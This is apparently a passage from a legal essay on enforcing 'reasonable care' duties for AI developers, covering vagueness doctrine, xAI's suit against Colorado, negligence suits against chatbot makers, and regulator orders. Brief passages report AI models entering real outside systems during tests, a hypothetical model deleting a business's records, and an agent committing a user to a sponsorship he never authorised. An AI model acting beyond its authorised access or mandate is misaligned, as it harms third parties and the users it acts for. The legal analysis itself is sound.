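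The FTC had also published a guide to data security in 2007 and brought complaints against other companies for similar failings. None of this bound Wyndham, but it showed the company what the agency objected to. The court decided only whether the case could go ahead, not whether Wyndham had broken the law.

The decision is less reassuring to a careful company than to a regulator. Wyndham had left out whole categories of protection. A company that had firewalls but bought cheaper ones than its rivals would have had a better argument, but it might still have lost, because it was entitled only to notice that a court could find against it.

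A statute can also be clear enough to satisfy the Constitution but too vague to copy into a court order. In the 2018 *LabMD* case, another appeals court refused to enforce an FTC order that required a company to have reasonable data security.

### What separated the laws that survived

| Case | Did the court judge real conduct? | What people could go by | Consequence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
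| *Nash* (1913) | Yes | Earlier cases on restraint of trade | Criminal | Upheld |
| *International Harvester* (1914) | Compared it with an imagined market | Very little | Criminal | Struck down |
| *Cohen Grocery* (1921) | Yes | No agreed comparison | Criminal | Struck down |
| *Hoffman Estates* (1982) | Yes | The village's written guidelines | Civil fines | Upheld |
| *Stanko* (1998) | Yes | A list of road conditions | Criminal | Struck down |
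| *Johnson* (2015) | No, an imagined crime | Inconsistent earlier decisions | Longer prison sentence | Struck down |
| *Wyndham* (2015) | Yes | A cost-benefit test, a guide and earlier complaints | Civil | Case allowed to proceed |
| *Dimaya* (2018) | No, an imagined crime | Inconsistent earlier decisions | Deportation | Struck down |

No single feature explains all the results. The sugar law was struck down even though the court was judging real conduct, and the Sherman Act was upheld even though it carries a criminal penalty. The laws that survived gave people something outside the challenged words to go by, such as earlier cases or official guidance. In *Cohen Grocery* and *Stanko*, the defendant's conduct was on the record, but even the people enforcing the law could not explain where the limit was.

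A civil duty of reasonable care for AI developers has much in common with the laws that survived vagueness challenges. It regulates businesses that have lawyers, and a court would be judging what a particular company did with a particular model. The imaginary reasonable person does not create the problem in *Johnson*, where judges had to invent the circumstances too. Jurors compare that person's choices with the defendant's in the same real circumstances. Courts can also use centuries of negligence cases to interpret "reasonable care", as they used older cases on restraint of trade to interpret the Sherman Act.

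But those cases involved hayricks, barges and spills, and Holmes relied on familiar practice as well as precedent. A developer estimating the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened is in a position similar to that of International Harvester, which had to work out a price for a market that did not exist. The comparison is strongest when a case depends on whether a test would have cut the risk by 0.3 points or 0.03, and much weaker when the developer ran no test or ignored a bad result.

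SB 1047 would probably have survived a vagueness challenge to the whole statute, because it defined the harms it covered and limited when the state could seek penalties. A company could still have argued that the law was too vague as applied to it, for example if it had tested for three weeks and the state thought it needed four. New York's original ban on "unreasonable risk" was more vulnerable because it had no such limit. But it applied a qualitative standard to a real decision to deploy a model, which legislatures may do under *Johnson*.

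### What xAI's complaint attacked

On 9 April 2026, xAI sued to stop Colorado's AI act before it took effect. Lawyers' summaries differ on whether the company attacked "reasonable care" as vague. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s Algorithmic Discrimination Law* lists the phrase among the disputed terms. Cahill (2026), in *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*, names three other terms and leaves it out, as does Mealey's *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State’s AI Act*.

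Those three terms, "high-risk artificial intelligence system", "algorithmic discrimination" and "historical discrimination", come from the introduction to xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Much later, on page 67 of 75, the complaint describes "reasonable care" and "reasonably foreseeable" as "undefined and uncertain", in a single sentence with no example or supporting case. xAI argued this better in a separate claim about interstate commerce, where it objected that a developer could not tell how much rebalancing of a model would amount to reasonable care.

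xAI put more work into the other terms. The act exempted efforts to "redress historical discrimination", and the company asked how far back that went and whether it included the treatment of Irish and Italian immigrants in the 19th century. It also asked whether one consumer's report would be "credible" enough to trigger a duty to notify the Attorney General. Questions like these are harder to answer from existing law than the meaning of reasonable care. The vagueness claim also did not mention the act's presumption of reasonable care, which gave developers a more definite target, although xAI considered some of the listed requirements vague too.

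xAI's best argument for a strict vagueness test was based on free speech. It argued that Grok's answers are expression, that the act would have forced it to change them, and that the statute therefore needed "narrow specificity". Colorado could have replied that it was regulating decisions about jobs, loans and housing, whatever software produced them. If a judge had accepted that reply, the statute would have faced the more lenient test for economic regulation.

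xAI also complained that the Attorney General, Phil Weiser, could both write the rules under the act and decide whom to prosecute, which it thought would let him target political opponents. This is an argument about the doctrine's second aim. But in *Hoffman Estates* the justices treated the power to make rules as a possible cure for vagueness, and they would not strike down an ordinance because of arbitrary enforcement that had not yet happened.

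### The federal government joins, and the case stops

The federal government joined the case on xAI's side on 24 April but did not support the vagueness claim. The Justice Department (2026) relied on equal protection, the constitutional guarantee against unjustified discrimination by the state. It objected that the act made companies prevent unintentional differences between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) also attributed free speech arguments to the department, but the department made only the equal protection claim in its own announcement. The judge let the government in under a civil rights statute that covers equal protection cases, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*.

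Three days later, a magistrate judge paused the case at the request of both sides and the federal government. Colorado's legislators were expected to rewrite the act, and no one wanted to litigate a text that might soon be replaced. Weiser had already agreed not to enforce the act until the legislative session ended and any new rules were complete, according to the National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026).

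The U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *Minute Order* (2026) gives xAI 28 days after the final adoption of rules to ask for a preliminary injunction, which would temporarily block the law while the case continues. Weiser cannot later investigate or take enforcement action over violations that occur before the court rules on that request or within 14 days afterwards. The order protects other companies as well as xAI, and it covers any replacement law passed in the same session. The parties agreed to the pause, and the magistrate judge did not consider whether xAI was likely to win.

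### After the repeal

The replacement act, signed on 14 May and effective from 1 January 2027, drops the duty of reasonable care, as Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) confirms. The sentence about "reasonable care" in xAI's complaint therefore no longer applies to any current provision, and the company would have to amend the complaint to challenge the new law.

The new act has vague terms of its own. A person who loses out on a job or a loan after an automated decision can ask for human review, but only "to the extent commercially reasonable". The state's rules, adopted on 19 November, fill in some of the detail by listing factors such as the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of a review and whether qualified staff are available, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A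 company that refuses a review must support its decision with specific evidence. This is the kind of clarification the justices had in mind in *Hoffman Estates*, though the list of road conditions in *Stanko* shows that listing factors doesn't always make a standard clear enough.

xAI has until 17 December to ask for an injunction, counting from 19 November. The deadline could be later if "final adoption" means the date the rules become final, 20 days after publication. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) warned on 27 November that xAI might not file. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, updated in mid-November, shows no ruling on vagueness or any other constitutional claim. The only activity in the case since April had been a lawyer's withdrawal in October.

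No court appears to have decided whether a statutory duty of reasonable care for AI developers is too vague. Judges have had little opportunity, since none of the provisions in California, Colorado and New York was in force for more than about a week.

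## Enforcing the duty through lawsuits after harm

Ordinary negligence law still applies to AI developers in California, Colorado and New York, because the veto and the repeals affected only the statutory duties. Injured people are suing under it, mostly against OpenAI over conversations with ChatGPT. No jury appears to have decided yet whether a chatbot's developer took reasonable care, but lawyers are disputing most of the steps in such a claim.

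### When a developer owes a duty

A claimant first has to establish that the developer owed them a duty. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used Character.AI, an app for talking to AI characters, before he died by suicide in 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, let most of the case go ahead. She held that the companies Garcia sued had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app and that Garcia had properly alleged a duty to reduce it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

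At that stage a judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true, so Conway did not decide whether the companies had been careless. Nobody decided that later either, because Character.AI and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle in January 2026. The court dismissed the suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). A settlement sets no precedent. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warned that early wins like Garcia's might give claimants false hope.

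A duty is harder to establish when a user attacks somebody else. In February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at a school. OpenAI's systems had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier for conversations about gun violence, and the company had closed it without telling the police. OpenAI now faces 41 suits in a federal court in California. One claimant relied on the duty of California psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replied that it should not have to meet a therapist's standard (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). It also argues that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots (Infobae, 2026, *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo*).

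OpenAI has a reasonable argument that it had no duty to warn the police, because the common law rarely requires anyone to warn about a stranger. That argument is less persuasive against a claim that ChatGPT's own answers encouraged the attack, because that claim is about what the company built. Whether there was a duty can therefore depend on how the claimant describes the carelessness.

English courts have dealt with few cases of this kind. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts backed by the Ministry of Justice and chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how it thought courts would decide them, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). Pinsent Masons notes that the statement does not bind judges. The Taskforce thought that existing law could cope with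 AI and that negligence would be the main basis for claims by people with no contract.

According to the summary in A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, a radiologist owes patients a duty of care whether or not she uses AI to read their scans. The developer of her scan-reading tool may also owe them one if it knew, or should have known, that the tool probably made harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to spot. The developer of a general-purpose model is much less likely to owe a duty, because the model has so many uses that a particular harm may be hard to foresee.

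The Taskforce thought it "not impossible" that a developer could be liable for creating a "source of danger" by releasing a model without suitable safeguards. It expected such cases to be rare, and compared the developer to a knife manufacturer who knows some customers will commit crimes. A&O Shearman doubted the comparison because misuse of an AI model could do far more damage. A knife manufacturer also can't watch a customer use the knife or take it back, whereas OpenAI flagged an account and closed it.

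### Careless conduct and defective products

Most of these claimants also allege that the chatbot was a defective product. This claim concerns the product rather than the company's conduct, so a company can lose it without having been careless. In California, if a claimant proves that a product's design caused an injury, the company may then have to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. In a negligence claim, the claimant has to prove that the company should have acted differently.

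OpenAI therefore has good reason to argue, as it did in the Tumbler Ridge cases, that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product. In *Garcia*, Conway treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in it.

The best-known verdict on a driver-assistance system rested on two product-defect claims, defective design and failure to warn. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash involving Autopilot. Jurors assigned two-thirds of the blame to the driver, who had looked down for a dropped phone, but still ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, mostly in punitive damages.

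Social media companies have also lost before a jury. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. The companies had mainly argued that free speech and a federal law on online content protected them. The judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the child regardless of the content. That helps people suing over a chatbot's design, but the ruling gives little guidance on how much care a developer must take, and Meta expects an appeals court to overturn it.

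State attorneys general are suing in a way that depends less on reasonable care. Eight sued OpenAI in their own states' courts on 14 October 2026, and Florida had sued in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge in the October suits as false claims of safety. The states rely on consumer laws, as *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) explains. To win on that charge, a state has to show that OpenAI's statements were misleading. Poor testing could help prove this, but a judge would not need to decide how many weeks of testing were enough.

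### Finding the missing precaution

Negligence claimants have to say what the company should have done. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, argue that the company could have stopped dangerous conversations, directed him to help or flagged his messages for human review. As evidence that this was possible, they point out that OpenAI already blocked requests for copyrighted material, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

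The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, extended this argument in an October 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to come off her seizure medication, and that she died after following it. OpenAI's published rules for its models firmly prohibit reproducing copyrighted text, but give less weight to the guidance against regulated medical advice. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* quotes the family's claim that OpenAI "knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed".

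The copyright comparison is good evidence that OpenAI could set firm limits, but weaker evidence that a medical limit would have worked as well. A program can check an answer against the text of a known book, but it has to interpret a conversation to recognise that someone is in danger. A stricter limit would also deny some people useful help. OpenAI has said that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week, so wrongly refusing 1% of them would affect three million people a week. A narrow rule against helping users plan withdrawal from prescription drugs would be easier to defend than a ban on medical advice.

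The Raines' suit is now part of *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California proceeding that brings similar claims before one judge. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that families were still fighting OpenAI in San Francisco on 1 December. No court appears to have ruled on whether the company was negligent towards Adam Raine.

### Records and experts

The developer holds much of the evidence, but American claimants can demand internal documents before trial. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, the claimants allege that OpenAI's investigators judged the threat credible and recommended telling the police, but that the company's global affairs team overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations played any part in the decision, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Internal emails from June 2025 could show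 which account is right.

OpenAI has asked the court to keep the account's full chat history sealed, arguing that publication could affect the Canadian police investigation. The history is more than 4,000 pages long, and the provincial government and the school district want to black out only the sensitive parts. On 17 December the judge will hear a newspaper publisher's request to open the records and OpenAI's request to move the litigation to British Columbia. Sealing the records would make it harder for other developers to learn from the case, though it would not by itself stop the claimants' lawyers from using them.

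Records matter even more when an AI agent has taken many steps by itself. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, describes a man who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at Davos and woke to find that it had agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. Yao proposes that courts use the interaction log to find where the agent departed from what the user had authorised. The log would help show what happened, but a claimant would still need an expert to explain which safeguard a careful developer would have added.

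If a company never kept the log, English judges may be able to draw conclusions against it. The Taskforce thought judges could treat a claimant's evidence more generously where the defendant's missing records caused the uncertainty. Without such a rule, a developer could make itself harder to sue by recording less.

### Proving that the omission caused the harm

OpenAI's defence in the Raine case is partly about causation. It blames any harm on Adam Raine's "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*). In suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that chatbots aren't liable when criminals use factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The claimants amended some of those suits, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton, 2026,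 *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

Someone else's wrongdoing does not always excuse a careless defendant. In Tindal's example, the borrower who left the stable door open had to pay for the stolen horse, because the purpose of shutting the door was to keep thieves out. Similarly, a developer that left out a safeguard meant to stop people from using a model to plan attacks should not escape liability merely because somebody planned one. However, according to Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, the English Taskforce thought developers were unlikely to be liable for misuse by bad actors unless the AI was obviously dangerous.

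A California law, AB 316, also prevents developers from defending themselves merely by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously. The parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an accidental overdose at 19, cite this law in their suit over drug advice from ChatGPT. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) quotes their claim that OpenAI is liable "no matter how clever, independent, willful" its system may be. For a negligence claim, that goes too far, because the parents still have to prove that OpenAI was careless and that its carelessness led to their son's death.

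The claimant usually has to show that the missing precaution would probably have prevented the harm. In the Tumbler Ridge cases, suppose there was a 70% chance that the police would have investigated a warning and a 60% chance that an investigation would have prevented the shooting. With these invented figures, a warning would have had a 42% chance of preventing the shooting, which is too low because the claimant needs more than 50%.

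The same requirement can defeat a claim over a precaution that was clearly worth taking. Suppose a $1 million test would have cut the chance of a $1 billion catastrophe from 0.5% to 0.3%. The test would have prevented $2 million of expected harm, so skipping it was negligent under the Hand formula. But it would have prevented only two in five catastrophes. If those figures were all the evidence, the developer would win every case, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it no reason to run the test.

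An expert could sometimes give jurors better evidence than those odds by running the missing test after the harm. A developer can keep an exact copy of a model, which was impossible with Menlove's hayrick. If the test finds the dangerous ability, jurors no longer have to rely on the test's average success rate. The Taskforce also suggested using simulations to compare the effects of different safeguards.

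English judges have occasionally relaxed the requirement when no one in the claimant's position could meet it. In *Fairchild* (2002), several employers had exposed workers to asbestos, and no one could show scientifically whose asbestos had caused the disease. The House of Lords held that it was enough for an employer to have materially increased the risk. Under that approach, the developer that skipped the $1 million test could be liable. But the courts have not applied it outside personal injury, and the Taskforce mentioned it only as a possibility.

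### A hypothetical claim over a testing incident

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

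The rest of this example is invented. During such a test, a model enters the ordering system of a small California wholesaler and deletes records. The wholesaler spends $80,000 to restore them and loses $120,000 in sales while the system is down. It sues the developer for negligence.

The duty should be easier to establish than in the Tumbler Ridge cases, because the developer's own test created the danger. But the claim might fall under California's exception for purely financial loss. To avoid the exception, the wholesaler would have to argue that deleting its records damaged its property, and the developer would reply that data does not count as property for this purpose.

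The wholesaler should argue that the developer failed to run a network check. This is much simpler than arguing that the developer ought to have trained a better-behaved model, which would require experts to show that a better training method existed. Before each test, a short program could have tried to reach an outside address and stopped the test if it succeeded. If the check cost $500 and would have cut the chance of a $200,000 loss by more than a quarter of a percentage point, it was worth running.

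The misconfiguration does not by itself prove negligence, because careful engineers also make mistakes. The wholesaler would want the network settings, the record of who had changed them, and any alerts about outgoing traffic. The case would be strong if an alert had gone off and nobody had read it, or if the developer had already discovered a similar intrusion and kept testing without checking the connection.

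Without such records, the wholesaler could ask the jury to infer carelessness from the accident itself. Courts allow this for accidents that don't normally happen when people take care, such as a falling bucket, provided the defendant controlled the cause. The inference is harder to draw for a new kind of test, because nobody knows how often careful developers have the same trouble. If the developer added the check afterwards, American evidence rules would generally stop the wholesaler from using that as proof of negligence, in order to protect companies that fix problems promptly.

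The wholesaler would still have to prove that the check would have found the connection. If the connection opened halfway through the test, a check at the start would have missed it, and the wholesaler should have named continuous monitoring instead. If a contractor set up the network incorrectly, the jury might divide the blame, but the developer could still be at fault for failing to check the contractor's work. The wholesaler's own weak password could reduce the damages it recovers.

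Even a strong claim might not be worth bringing, because experts could cost more than the $200,000 at stake. If the model had entered the system and changed nothing, the wholesaler would probably have no negligence claim, however careless the test had been. A state may be better able to sue. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, according to Bernard and Hendrix.

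### Losses that damages can't cover

For a catastrophe, the problem is instead that the loss could be far larger than anything the developer could pay. Suppose a company with $100 billion in assets releases a model that could cause $10 trillion of harm. A safeguard that cut the chance of this by one in 100,000 would prevent $100 million of expected harm, but it would save the company only $1 million in expected damages. If the safeguard cost $5 million, the threat of a lawsuit would not make it worth buying, as in Shavell's example of the restaurant owner.

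Lawsuits cannot address some injuries. Damages for a death go to the survivors, so if a disaster killed everyone, no one would be left to bring a lawsuit. Courts can also reject claims over less extreme harms. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a case in which a federal court in New York dismissed claims over gambling addiction because the state's product liability law required a physical injury. People who became dependent on a chatbot could face the same objection there.

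When a careful developer's system causes harm, the victims bear the loss, as Blyth did. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care can't eliminate the risk they pose to others.

### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that a duty of reasonable care is not enough, at least for the most dangerous systems. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposed that courts treat training and releasing advanced AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, as they treat blasting with explosives. A developer would then be liable for harm arising from the risks that make the activity abnormally dangerous, no matter how careful the developer had been.

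A claimant would no longer have to identify a precaution the developer failed to take. Weil thinks this matters because the most useful precautions may be ones no court could identify, such as safety research that nobody has done yet. A developer that expected to pay for every accident would have a reason to do that research, or to delay a model it could not make safe.

Strict liability alone does not help when the developer can't pay, so Weil also proposed compulsory insurance and much larger punitive damages after smaller accidents. Suppose a flaw has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe and a one-in-1,000 chance of causing a minor accident that the developer could pay for. A $10 billion punitive award after the minor accident would add $10 million to the developer's expected costs, roughly the expected loss from the catastrophe that it would otherwise have ignored.

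American courts would probably resist an award of that size. They normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and in 2003 the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards above nine times the actual loss would be constitutional. If the minor accident did $1 million of damage, Weil's award would be 10,000 times the loss. Compulsory insurance is more realistic and would give insurers a reason to inspect developers before an accident, but no insurer could cover $10 trillion.

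Critics of strict liability also worry that it would discourage useful models. A developer would pay for all the harm its model caused but receive only part of the benefit, since a drug discovered with the model's help might save people who never paid the developer anything. The objection is fair, but a government could subsidise useful research instead of leaving accident victims to bear the cost. Courts might also refuse to call AI abnormally dangerous, because American law generally excludes activities in common use from that category. The answer could depend on whether a court considered using chatbots, which is very common, or training frontier models, which only a few companies do.

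In England, strict liability for products generally covers AI only when it is part of a physical object such as a car, according to A&O Shearman. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, plans to review whether this liability should also cover software.

Strict liability would remove the argument about what was reasonable, but the claimant would still have to prove causation. Setting the punitive damages would also require the same guesswork as the Hand formula, because someone would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that had not happened. If one expert put that chance at one in a million and another at one in 100,000, Weil's award would be $10 billion under the first estimate and $100 billion under the second.

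## How regulators enforce duties of reasonableness

A regulator can act before anyone gets hurt, and it can pay for experts that a small business suing alone could not afford. But it still has to prove that a company broke its duty, and its orders have to specify what the company should change. Critics who call reasonableness unenforceable have a strong precedent in a 2018 American decision about data security, but British inspectors have enforced a similar duty in workplaces since the 1970s.

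### The order against LabMD

LabMD was a laboratory that tested samples for cancer. In about 2005 somebody put LimeWire, a program for sharing music and videos, on the billing manager's computer, against company policy. Her settings let other LimeWire users download anything in her documents folder. For most of a year this included a file with the names, birth dates, social security numbers and other details of 9,300 people. Tiversa, a data security firm, downloaded the file in 2008 and offered to sell LabMD its services. LabMD refused, and Tiversa later arranged for the FTC to receive the file.

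The FTC decided that LabMD's data security was unreasonable and therefore an unfair practice. In 2016 it ordered the company to set up a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information. The Eleventh Circuit set the order aside in *LabMD, Inc. v. Fed. Trade Comm'n* (2018) because the order held the company to "an indeterminable standard of reasonableness".

The court ruled on the FTC's order, not on whether careless data security is unlawful. It traced the FTC's standard to negligence law and assumed, for the sake of argument, that LabMD's negligence was an unfair practice. TeachPrivacy, a blog on privacy law, pointed out that this avoided a conflict with the *Wyndham* decision.

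The court required the FTC's orders to be as precise as injunctions, because the penalties for breaking either are severe. A judge can hold a company in contempt for breaking an injunction, but only on clear and convincing evidence, which is more than a claimant needs in an ordinary negligence case.

Suppose the FTC complained that LabMD's new programme lacked some safeguard, which the court called "x". LabMD's expert would testify that a reasonable programme did not need x, and an equally qualified expert for the FTC would disagree. Nothing in the order would help the judge choose between them, so the FTC would lose. If the judge sided with the FTC anyway, she would be adding x to the order retroactively. The FTC might then ask for y, and later z, until the judge was in effect helping to run the company.

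Judges and juries choose between experts in negligence trials all the time, so disagreement between experts can't by itself make a duty unenforceable. A contempt hearing, however, is supposed to enforce a decision that somebody has already made, and the FTC had not made one about x. It had acted like Raz's arbitrator, who announces that his decision is correct without saying what it is.

The court may have gone too far in suggesting that nobody could prove a breach of such an order. If LabMD had set up no programme at all, it would have struggled to find an expert to call that reasonable. The order the court set aside also had some quite precise parts, which required LabMD to put a named employee in charge of security, hire an assessor with listed qualifications every two years, and notify the people in the file within 60 days.

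They also described an order that would probably have worked. If the FTC had complained only about LimeWire, it could have ordered LabMD to make it impossible for employees to install unauthorised programs. A regulator can therefore rely on a broad duty to show that a company did wrong, as long as the order that follows is specific.

This limits what the LabMD case means for AI. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first unfair practice, so it depends heavily on its orders. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could also have sought penalties for some breaches of the duty itself. To get an injunction, the Attorney General would have had to ask for something definite. An order to "take reasonable care" would have been too indefinite, like the order against LabMD, but an order to run a particular test listed in the company's own protocol would not.

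### How the FTC changed its orders

The FTC rewrote its standard data security order after losing in court. In *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020), Andrew Smith, then head of its consumer protection bureau, described the changes in seven orders from 2019. The orders still required a comprehensive security programme, but they also listed safeguards against the failings in each case, such as yearly staff training, encryption or a system for installing software updates. Outside assessors had to show the evidence for their conclusions, and every two years the FTC could refuse to approve an assessor. A senior officer had to certify each year that the company was complying.

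Smith did not mention that the word "reasonable" had almost disappeared from the FTC's new orders. Milch and Bieler (2020), in *A New Decade and New Cybersecurity Orders at the FTC*, found "reasonably" in the security requirements of only two of the seven orders, once in each. The older orders they counted had used "reasonable" or "reasonably" three to five times. The new orders required the listed safeguards "at a minimum", which left companies unsure what else they needed. Milch and Bieler thought the answer was still reasonable security, because the FTC continued to accuse companies of lacking it in its complaints. They expected the same contest between experts if the FTC ever tried to enforce the unlisted part.

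They were right about the unlisted part, but the FTC no longer needs it in most disputes, since a company that skips its yearly training has broken the order whatever "at a minimum" means. No appeals court had tested the new wording when Milch and Bieler wrote. All but one of the FTC's data security orders since 2002 had come from settlements, in which companies routinely give up their right to appeal. As a result, the old wording lasted 16 years before anyone persuaded a court to reject it.

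### Lost laptops and an inconsistent fine

A second American regulator, the federal health department (HHS), lost in court in 2021 for different reasons. It had fined the M.D. Anderson Cancer Center in Texas $4,348,000 after the hospital lost patients' data three times in 2012 and 2013. A thief took a laptop with the records of 29,021 people, and a trainee and a visiting researcher each lost a USB drive with thousands more. None of the devices was encrypted.

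HHS's security rule required a hospital to "implement a mechanism" to encrypt patient data or adopt some other reasonable and appropriate protection. M.D. Anderson agreed that encryption was reasonable in its case, so the only question was whether it had a mechanism. It had a written policy and gave staff encryption devices and training in how to use them. The Fifth Circuit held in *University of Texas M.D. Anderson Cancer Center v. HHS* (2021) that this was enough. The rule did not specify how well the mechanism had to work or how strictly the hospital had to enforce it.

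HHS lost this point because its rule was too narrow, not too vague. If the rule had required the hospital to take reasonable care that staff encrypted their devices, HHS could have argued that the hospital should have enforced its own policy.

The court's other reasons are more of a warning to regulators who enforce flexible duties. A Cedars-Sinai employee had lost an unencrypted laptop with the records of more than 33,000 patients, and HHS had imposed no penalty. The department replied that it judged each case on its facts. The judges agreed that it had to, but said it also had to explain why it treated similar cases differently, since otherwise it could excuse its friends and punish its enemies. The department had also applied an annual limit of $1.5 million for each type of violation, when Congress had set $100,000. By the time of the appeal, the government conceded that it could not defend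 more than $450,000, and the court cancelled the whole penalty.

TeachPrivacy thought the court made some good points but was unrealistic in places. The court's demand for consistency seems fair. If a state fined one AI developer for testing a model for only three weeks and ignored a rival that tested for two, it should have a reason, perhaps that the rival's model was much less capable. An agency can give such reasons only if it keeps a record of its earlier decisions.

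### "So far as is reasonably practicable"

Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and other people affected by their work, "so far as is reasonably practicable". It covers employers as different as steelworks, councils and hairdressers, and an employer who breaches these duties commits a crime.

The phrase is older than the Act. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a widow sued under an earlier mining law after her husband, a miner, died when the side of an underground roadway collapsed. Lord Justice Asquith said that the mine's owner had to weigh the risk, before any accident, against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner could leave out a precaution only if the risk was insignificant compared with that sacrifice, so that there was a "gross disproportion" between them. The Coal Board lost because it failed to prove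 that supporting this roadway was not reasonably practicable.

This is stricter than the Hand formula, but British law has never fixed how large a disproportion counts as gross. At the inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in the 1980s, the regulator suggested that gross disproportion might require a cost of up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, and ten times for high risks to the public. In the earlier example of an AI developer, the weak test cost $2 million, nearly seven times as much as the $300,000 of expected harm it prevented. The developer could skip the test under the Hand formula or a factor of three, but would have to run it under a factor of ten.

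The European Commission argued that the British duty was too weak because it wrongly excused employers from precautions that were not reasonably practicable. A European directive made employers responsible for ensuring workers' safety "in every aspect related to the work", with a narrow exception for events beyond their control. In case C-127/05 (2007), the European Court of Justice dismissed the challenge. It held that the Commission had not shown that the directive made employers liable without fault, or that the British wording gave workers too little protection. The Commission's complaint made sense only if "reasonably practicable" had enough meaning to limit what employers had to do.

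Elliott and Appleby, in *Legislation and proportionality*, credit the Act with helping to cut deaths at work from more than 650 a year to fewer than 200. They accept that other trends contributed. Mines and heavy industry employ far fewer people than they did in 1974, so the fall can't show how much this wording achieved.

### Who has to prove it

Section 40 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* makes the wording easier to enforce. In most criminal trials the prosecution has to prove everything, but under section 40 the accused must prove that it was "not reasonably practicable to do more than was in fact done". SHP (2023) reports that when clients ask after an accident whether they had done enough, their lawyers tell them to start with this section.

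In 1975, an MP asked the government to move the burden of proof back to the prosecution. The minister, Harold Walker, refused, saying that an employer in this position would already have considered which precautions were practicable, because the law required it (Hansard (1975)). The Court of Appeal took a similar view in *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), when it rejected an argument that section 40 violated the presumption of innocence. The court also relied on the fact that the defendant could not go to prison. That reason is weaker now, because Parliament added prison sentences for individuals in 2008.

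*R v Chargot* (2008) shows how much section 40 helps the prosecution. A worker died when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over and buried him under its load, and nobody could establish exactly why. The House of Lords held that the prosecution had only to prove that his employer had exposed him to a real risk. It did not have to identify a precaution the employer had failed to take, which a claimant in negligence usually must do.

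Section 40 would reverse the result of the Eleventh Circuit's imaginary hearing. In that hearing, two equally good experts disagreed about x, and the FTC lost because it had to prove that a reasonable programme included it. Under section 40, a British employer whose expert was only as convincing as the prosecution's would be found guilty. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, as it would be in many cases about catastrophic risks from AI. If equally credible experts disagreed about how far a fourth week of testing would reduce the risk, the side with the burden would lose.

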